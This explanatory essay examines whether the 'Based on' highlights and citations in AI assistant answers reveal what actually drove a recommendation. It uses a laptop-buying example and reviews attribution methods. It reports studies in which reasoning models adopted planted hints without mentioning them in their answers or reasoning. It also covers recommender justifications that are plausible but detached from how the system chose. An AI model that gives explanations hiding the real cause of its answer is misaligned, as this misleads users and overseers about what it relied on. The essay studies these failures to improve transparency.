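Suppose the buyer adds, "My brother works in IT and swears by ThinkPads." The assistant recommends a 14-inch ThinkPad and shows "Based on: 'rather small and portable'". If it would have chosen another brand without the brother's opinion, its answer depended on that opinion, but the explanation doesn't show it. A model that writes its own "Based on" line may well omit the brother's opinion, because a buyer's stated need sounds like a better reason than a relative's taste.

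Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a cue in the context could change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues found the same in 2025 for models trained to reason at length before they answer.

A typical experiment adds a misleading hint to an exam question, for example that a professor favours a certain wrong answer. If the model then gives that answer, the hint was probably the cause, and the researchers can check whether the model mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) collected 10,506 cases in which 12 reasoning models gave the hinted answer. In more than half of these cases, the answer text did not mention the hint. In 11.8% of all the cases, neither the answer text nor the reasoning before it mentioned the hint.

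*Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its answers. Most users read only the answer, so they would not learn of the hint.

In Young's study, models acknowledged a professor's opinion more often than other hints, mentioning it in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases. This figure is uncertain because it is hard to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In *Lie to Me*, the overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7% under one automatic judge and 82.6% under another, and their rates for hints that appeal to someone's opinion differed by 43 percentage points.

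*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Sampling several explanations for the same question sharply raises the chance that at least one mentions a professor's opinion, but hardly raises it for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

This is a fair defence of written reasoning, but it excuses leaving the brother out of a "Based on" line only if the buyer reads the line as evidence and not as a full summary.

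Experiments with hints planted in exam questions show that a stated opinion can sway an answer that doesn't mention it. That this also happens with recommendations is an inference. The evidence that tone sways answers is weaker still. An assistant might well suggest a simpler laptop to a buyer who sounds nervous about technology, but these experiments did not vary how anxious or confident the user sounded. Tone would also be hard to highlight, because it may not come from any particular words.

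### A faithful highlight that looks wrong

A buyer can also reject a line that correctly shows what the assistant used. Suppose the buyer asked early on, "Will it run Linux?" and later wrote, "Forget Linux, I'll use Windows." The assistant still recommends a laptop because of its good Linux support. A faithful line would read "Based on: 'Will it run Linux?'" The buyer would probably think the line was broken, but the mistake is in the recommendation.

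Huang and colleagues found a real conversation of this kind. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming another such method. The model copied a setting from its old UMAP code into the new code, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the old reply from the context, the model wrote correct code. The faulty code therefore depended on a reply the user had told the model to abandon, and a faithful highlight would have included that reply.

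How that user would react to a highlight is a guess, because nobody showed them one. But ContextCite traced a refusal to an unexpected sentence, which suggests that even a researcher could mistake a faithful highlight for a wrong one.

If a company tuned its lines on complaints, the one about Linux would soon disappear, while the assistant went on recommending laptops for Linux.

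## Which kind of highlight does each purpose need, and how can it be produced?

A buyer may look at the highlighted passages under an answer for several reasons, and highlights that help with one can be useless for another.

| What the buyer wants to do | What the display has to provide | In the laptop conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check a factual claim | A passage that supports the claim, even if the model never relied on it | The shop's page, which gives the weight as 1.3 kilograms |
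| Correct a misunderstanding | The words that drove the answer, even if they don't support it | "up to £800", which the assistant misread as £1,800 |
| Decide which personal data to delete | Every stored item the assistant can draw on, even if it made no difference this time | All the old chats, memories and files, including the chat about a printer |
| Judge how far to rely on the answer | What the answer depended on, and a way to check whether that was a good reason | The wish for portability, if the assistant would otherwise have chosen another laptop |

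To check a claim, a reader needs highlighted passages that fully support it, however those passages were chosen. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, give the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the DR Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If an assistant gives the right date but cites only the report, the reader still has to find out whether Kinshasa is the capital. Buchmann and Gurevych therefore want models to cite supporting documents even for facts the models already know. A list of only the passages the model used might leave those documents out.

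To correct a system's misunderstanding, a person needs to see its real cause, even if it looks odd. *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces* (Vig, 2010) describes a hypothetical film recommender that suggests zombie films to Fred because he has rated many of them highly. Fred saw those films as a child and has since lost interest in zombies. He can correct the system if it shows him that zombies are the reason, but not if it shows a director he likes instead, even if he finds that reason more convincing.

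A short list of the most influential passages is wrong for deciding what to delete, because it can omit private information that didn't affect the answer. The printer chat had no effect on the laptop recommendation, but it may contain an address the buyer would rather not have stored.

Quoting the user's own words helps least when the purpose is reliance. A reader can learn something new from a cited document, but the buyer already knows that they asked for something "rather small and portable", so the quotation confirms only that the assistant has those words. The buyer needs a citation to the shop's page to check whether the laptop really is light, and a test of dependence to find out whether the assistant would have recommended it to anyone.

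### The case for a good reason

Designers of recommender systems have long defended explanations that don't reveal how the system works. They rely on a distinction, summarized in *Justification vs. Transparency* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2023), between faithfully showing how the system selected an item (transparency) and giving a plausible reason why the item suits the user (justification). That reason may have no connection with the algorithm. Companies often choose justification because the algorithm is too complicated to explain or because they want to keep it secret.

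Guesmi and colleagues trace the distinction partly to Vig, Sen and Riedl (2009), who introduced film explanations called *Tagsplanations*. A typical one is that *Fargo* was recommended because users have tagged it "quirky" and the person seems to like quirky films. The program estimates how much someone likes a tag from their ratings of films that carry it. To estimate how well the tag "action" fits *Die Hard*, it checks whether people who like action films tend to rate *Die Hard* highly. Both calculations work even if the recommender itself didn't use tags.

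In a survey on the film website MovieLens, more than 80% of those who saw the best version of the explanation agreed that it helped them understand the recommendation, decide whether they would like the film, and tell whether it suited their mood. Vig also asked people about films they had already seen, and again more than 80% thought the explanation was good. This is a sensible check because someone who has seen *Fargo* can tell whether it is quirky without knowing anything about the algorithm.

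*Explanations in recommender systems*, a set of textbook slides, argues that explanations should be judged by their usefulness. If a neural network has matched a product to a customer's requirements, comparing the features the customer asked for with those the product offers will help them, but disclosing the network's computations won't.

This argument is strong for a laptop. "You asked for something portable, and this one weighs 1.3 kilograms" is worth telling the buyer regardless of why the assistant chose that laptop, and the buyer can check both the request and the weight. It also gives evidence that the laptop meets the buyer's wish, which the "Based on" line only quotes.

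The argument is weaker when the company also wants to sell something. The same slides list persuasion among the goals of explanations and note that a recommender may emphasize a product's good points and omit the bad ones. Maes, Michiels and Smets warn in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* that language models can produce plausible but inaccurate justifications for very large numbers of people. Even an accurate justification wouldn't have helped Fred remove the zombies.

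### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

If highlights are meant to be useful, the obvious measure is whether people make better decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measured this with 1,626 people and three tasks. In two of them, people judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 law-school admission questions. They got advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were on their own. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. Participants earned more for correct answers, so blindly following the AI was not the best strategy.

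Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was a set of highlighted words. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone, but the explanations didn't measurably improve their performance. On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with only the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the AI's recommended label.

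The average combines two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's recommendation made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and the law-school questions, less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was good.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people did 5% better with highlights than without. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that this taught them to rely on it less. Highlights may therefore be safest for users who can find the AI's errors without them.

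Bansal and colleagues also replaced the automatic highlights from LIME, which estimates what influenced the model, with phrases that one of the researchers had picked by hand simply as good reasons. The change did not significantly affect accuracy. Yet on the beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw the hand-picked phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A company that tested usefulness by asking its users would have counted the hand-picked phrases as an improvement.

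Neither plausible highlights nor highlights from a method designed to be faithful improved people's decisions. Knowing what an answer depended on isn't enough to judge it if the person can't tell whether that was a good reason. Participants in a pilot study accepted somewhat fewer wrong recommendations when the AI also highlighted the words that counted against its advice. Doing this only when the AI's confidence was low made people less inclined to follow it in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. An assistant recommending a laptop could similarly point out that "I edit some video" is a reason to choose a larger screen.

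Highlights in language models' answers have shown the same mixture of benefit and harm. In *HoT* (2025), the model marks facts in the question and refers to them in its reasoning. In an experiment with 240 judgements, people took 47 seconds to decide whether a highlighted answer was right, compared with 62 seconds without highlights. But the highlights also tended to make them believe the answer was right. Because models give more right answers than wrong ones, *HoT* estimates that highlights would still improve people's accuracy on real sets of questions. However, anything that made people say "correct" more often would produce some of that gain.

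*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) examined the explanations that had misled people. In 60 to 65% of people's errors, the answer and explanation sounded plausible but did not answer the question. Another 30 to 35% involved words that the question and the evidence had in common. In one case, the evidence gave the correct answer of 15 teams, but many people settled on 30 because "30 teams" appeared nearby. Matching words also attracted the models' citations in the planting experiments. A quotation that repeats the user's own wording may be especially likely to mislead them.

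### Citing during or after writing

Companies that want better citations must first decide when to add them. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares four methods that cite while writing the answer with four that add citations to a finished text. Seven of the eight methods used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

On one set of questions with source documents, the most advanced method that added citations after writing included 75% of the correct citations, compared with 37% for the most advanced method that added them during writing. In a fact-checking task, citing during writing was more often correct (94% against 75%) but had much lower coverage, the share of correct citations included (27% against 74%). The fact-checking figures need some caution because the paper defines correctness as a combination of precision and recall, and defines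 recall and coverage in almost the same words, so it is hard to see how correctness could reach 94% when coverage is 27%.

Giving the models a search system to find sources helped more than anything else. In the fact-checking task, it raised correctness from 27% to 77% when the models cited sources as they wrote.

For most high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written. This is reasonable advice for someone who wants to check facts, but they scored only whether the citations were correct, not whether they were faithful. For the buyer whose budget the assistant misread, a search after the answer would look for a passage that fits a £1,800 laptop, and "up to £800" doesn't fit.

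To check a fact, a reader needs the right sentence as well as the right document. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked models to follow every claim with a document number and an exact quotation. On questions with Wikipedia sources, Qwen3-8B scored 34 out of 100 for choosing the right documents but only 13 for quoting the right passages. Replacing each inexact quotation with the most similar text in the cited document raised the scores to 81 and 62. Another version guaranteed exact quotations by limiting the model, at each point in a quotation, to words that came next in the document. It scored 75 and 55.

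The gains were much smaller in medicine, where the score for passages rose from 6 to 24. In the medical answers, 82% of the citations pointed to the first two of five documents. So an assistant may choose which of the user's remarks to quote based partly on where the remark appears in the context, and not only on how well it fits.

### Reading the source from the model's computations

The remaining methods try to get closer to what the model used. The oldest, MIRAGE, comes from Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It begins by finding the parts of the answer that needed the context at all. For each token, it compares the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the context:

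shift = sum over all possible tokens t of p(t with context) × ln[p(t with context) / p(t without context)]

Suppose the model has written "I recommend a" and can continue only with "14-inch" or "15-inch". The probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40 with the conversation in its context, and 0.20 and 0.80 without it. The shift is 0.60 × ln 3 + 0.40 × ln 0.5, or about 0.38. The shift would be zero if the conversation made no difference.

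For each token with a large shift, MIRAGE then takes the word the model would have chosen without the context, here "15-inch". It uses gradients to measure how strongly each word of the context affects the gap between the probabilities of "14-inch" and "15-inch", and cites the documents that contain the words with the strongest effect.

This design suits the laptop problem, because an assistant that recommends the same laptop to everyone would show hardly any shift. However, one version of MIRAGE counts a shift as large if it exceeds the answer's average by one standard deviation. Some tokens may pass that threshold even when the context had little effect on any token in the answer, so a company would also need to set a fixed minimum shift.

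Qi and colleagues took long answers that two models had written with citations, removed the citations and used MIRAGE to add new ones. Citation F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 30.6 to 45.6 out of 100 with Zephyr 7B, but only from 26.0 to 27.6 with Llama 2, where a smaller share of the citations was correct. They tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters, and they warn that MIRAGE can give redundant citations when several documents repeat the same information. MIRAGE also requires access to the model's internal computations and extra calculations for each selected token.

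An entailment model scored the citations, so these figures measure whether the cited documents supported the answers. For faithfulness, Qi and colleagues rely on examples. In one, the user asked how a library book sets off an alarm, and the answer claimed that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms. One retrieved passage explained that a code stops a home alarm set off by accident. The model itself cited this passage, but MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success because stopping an alarm isn't preventing one. But the keypad claim may well have come from a misreading of that passage, in which case MIRAGE missed the cause. Removing the passage and running the model again would help show whether the claim depended on it.

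### Ablation as a reward

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal tests to choose citations and to train a model to write better ones. For a statement r, a context C and a set of cited sentences E, they add up two scores:

drop = ln p(r | C) − ln p(r | C without E)

hold = ln p(r | E alone) − ln p(r | C)

reward = drop + hold = ln p(r | E alone) − ln p(r | C without E)

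The drop corresponds to comprehensiveness, and the hold corresponds to sufficiency with the sign reversed, so that a high value is good. The probability with the full context cancels out.

This reward handles overlapping remarks surprisingly well. With the earlier probabilities for the two remarks about portability, and the rest of the conversation always in place, the possible citations earn these rewards:

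| Cited remarks | Probability with only these remarks about portability | Probability without them | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "rather small and portable" | 0.76 | 0.78 | −0.03 |
| "I travel a lot for work" | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 |

Citing both is clearly best, but adding "Thanks!" to the citation would leave the reward at 1.39 because the formula doesn't penalize length. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude most candidates longer than 384 tokens. When they trained a model on the best-scoring citations without correcting for length, it learned to cite too much. On questions that need several documents, the average citation grew to 153 tokens and F1 fell to 60.5, compared with 71.5 when they corrected for length.

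In the simplest version, a model writes its answer, proposes ten sets of citations for each statement, and keeps the set with the highest reward. Removing duplicates leaves about five sets to score, and each requires two probability calculations. Chuang and colleagues also trained the model on the selected citations from 2,000 documents, after which it cites better without any removal tests. Selection alone raised the F1 score from 73.8 to 77.5, training alone raised it to 77.9, and using both raised it to 79.1. The results were close to those of Anthropic's Citations feature.

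Selection works only if a good citation is among the candidates. If praise for ThinkPads from the buyer's brother decided the recommendation, but the model never proposes citing it, the reward can't select it. Training teaches the model to cite the kinds of passages that tended to matter, but nobody checks whether the passage cited in a given answer mattered there.

### One attention head

*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous submission, offers a method that takes less computation and doesn't ask the model to cite. It uses a single attention head that tends to point to the source of whatever the model is writing. To find this head, the researchers had the model answer 200 questions about documents, used a similarity program to match each part of each answer to a source sentence, and selected the head whose attention most often fell on the matching sentence.

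When the model writes a new answer, the software adds up this head's attention to each source sentence. It gives no citation if the attention is too spread out, which it measures by

score = largest share of attention − (entropy of the shares / maximum possible entropy)

Entropy measures spread. If four remarks received 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the attention, the score would be about 0.02. If each received 25%, the score would be 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, which is below the threshold of −0.7, so the software would cite nothing.

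The method reached F1 scores between 82.7 and 86.4 on four models. It also leaves the answer unchanged, whereas instructing GPT-4o to cite as it wrote lowered the quality of its answers from 78.2 to 69.4.

But a similarity program chose the head, so the method favours a head that points to sentences resembling the answer. AT2 also reads attention, but it uses ablations to learn which heads matter. *Reading Citations from Attention* reports no removal test, and its limitations section discusses a different technique, so its results deserve more checking than usual.

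Buchmann and Gurevych got more mixed results from attention. It beat models' own citations by at least 10% on average on two additional datasets, but partly failed when an answer required complex reasoning or was very short. Combining attention, the model's own citations and a search program worked more reliably. They also found that models cite well when one document contains the answer but often miss some evidence when they must combine several documents. GPT-5.2 found all the evidence for the simple questions it answered correctly, but only 87% for questions that linked two to four facts.

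The next table compares several methods on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark for answers about long documents. All used Llama-3.1-8B or a version of it that other researchers had trained to cite.

| How the system chooses citations | Citation F1 | Does it test dependence for this answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model cites because the prompt asks it to | 19.7 | No |
| ContextCite with 32 ablations | 64.3 | Yes |
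| A program matches similar sentences afterwards | 68.0 | No |
| The model cites after training on example citations | 73.8 | No |
| The same model, with ablation rewards in training and selection | 79.1 | Yes, for the citations it proposes |
| One attention head | 83.5 | No |

Matching similar sentences scored higher than ContextCite, even though ContextCite tests most directly whether a statement depended on a passage. This makes sense because GPT-4o scored the methods by judging whether each passage supported the statement. If a model misreads a passage, ContextCite loses points for correctly identifying it as the source. The table can help a company choose highlights for checking facts, but it can't show which method best identifies what the model used.

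### Choosing evidence first, and keeping a log

In what Buchmann and Gurevych call attribution-first, the model selects its evidence before it writes. It might pick "rather small and portable" and "up to £800", then write the recommendation from those two remarks. If the software removes everything else before the model writes, this is the select-then-predict design again, which doesn't reveal why the model chose those remarks. The model can still use the remarks it didn't select if the software leaves them in place.

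The approach also needs several model calls per answer, and Buchmann and Gurevych left it out of their experiments because it was slow and complex.

For decisions about personal data, a good log is more suitable than any of these methods. Huynh, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?*, built one for Mycroft, an open-source voice assistant. They wrote templates for typical events, such as "this app sent this piece of personal data to this service because of this request", and changed Mycroft's software to fill in the blanks whenever such an event occurred. The records form a graph that connects each action to the request and data behind it. A user can ask "Which services got my personal data?" and hear, for example, which one received their location.

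A company could extend this to memory by recording which chats went into each stored note. The note "travels often, prefers light devices" would then be linked to the complaint about the airports, and a buyer who deleted that chat could see that the note still existed. The log would show where the data had gone but not whether it had changed a recommendation, and the first matters more for deletion.

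Logging requires little computation, and Huynh and colleagues consider it easy for a platform to record which app requested which data. Following the data further is harder and takes a good deal of cooperation from other companies, because many apps run on their computers and the platform can't inspect the code. A log is also a new collection of personal data. On a shared device, anyone in the room might ask for it, so Huynh and colleagues recommend checking the user's identity and storing less precise times and places.

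### Wording, gaps and a remove button

Much of the problem with "Based on" is the wording, which is easy to change. The table matches each kind of evidence with a claim it can support.

| What the company has established | What the display can claim |
| --- | --- |
| The passage was in the context. | "The assistant had this remark when it answered." |
| The passage fits the recommendation. | "This fits your wish for something 'rather small and portable'." |
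| A program applied the user's limit to every laptop. | "I searched only for laptops up to £800." |
| The recommendation usually changed in repeated tests without the passage. | "Without this remark, the assistant usually chose a different laptop." |

A partial list should be labeled as partial where people see it. OpenAI warns on its help page that ChatGPT's sources may be incomplete, but a note beside the list, such as "3 of 6 chats shown, saved memories not included", would show the buyer what is missing. When the buyer wants to delete data, the interface should direct them to the complete log.

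A button that removes a highlighted passage and generates a new answer would let people act on the highlight. A buyer who no longer cares about portability could remove that wish from the request and get a new recommendation, which is useful whatever caused the first one. There is some evidence that people would use such a button. Vig's Movie Tuner let people ask for a film similar to the one on screen but with, say, more action or less violence. In its first three weeks, 700 of the 1,600 people who saw it tried it, and they made 7,000 requests.

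A single click is weak evidence of whether the recommendation depends on the removed remark. Suppose the assistant recommends a certain laptop 80% of the time. If the remark mattered a great deal, the figure might fall to 20% without it, and the buyer would see a different laptop with a probability of 0.80. If the remark didn't matter at all, the buyer would still see a different laptop with a probability of 0.20, by chance. A different laptop is therefore four times as likely if the remark mattered. A buyer who saw one, and had thought both possibilities equally likely, should now be 80% sure that the remark mattered. If three separate attempts all produced a different laptop, the ratio would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the buyer could be about 98% sure.

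If the laptop stays the same, the buyer can conclude even less, because the remark about travel may have been enough to produce the same recommendation without the one they removed. The button should therefore let users remove several remarks at once. It also has to remove any memory or earlier reply that repeats those remarks, or warn users that the repetition is still in the context.

The company can run the fuller ablation tests described earlier. Because they take extra computation, it might run them only when a user asks why the assistant chose that laptop.

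Suppose it has done so and found that the laptop's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.20 without the two remarks about portability, and hardly changes when it merely rewords them. In place of "Based on: 'rather small and portable'", the display could read:

"The shop lists this laptop at 1.3 kg, which fits your wish for something 'rather small and portable'. If you had mentioned neither that nor travelling for work, the assistant would probably have chosen a different laptop. Other parts of the conversation may also have affected the choice."

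If the company hasn't run the test, it should leave out the middle sentence.
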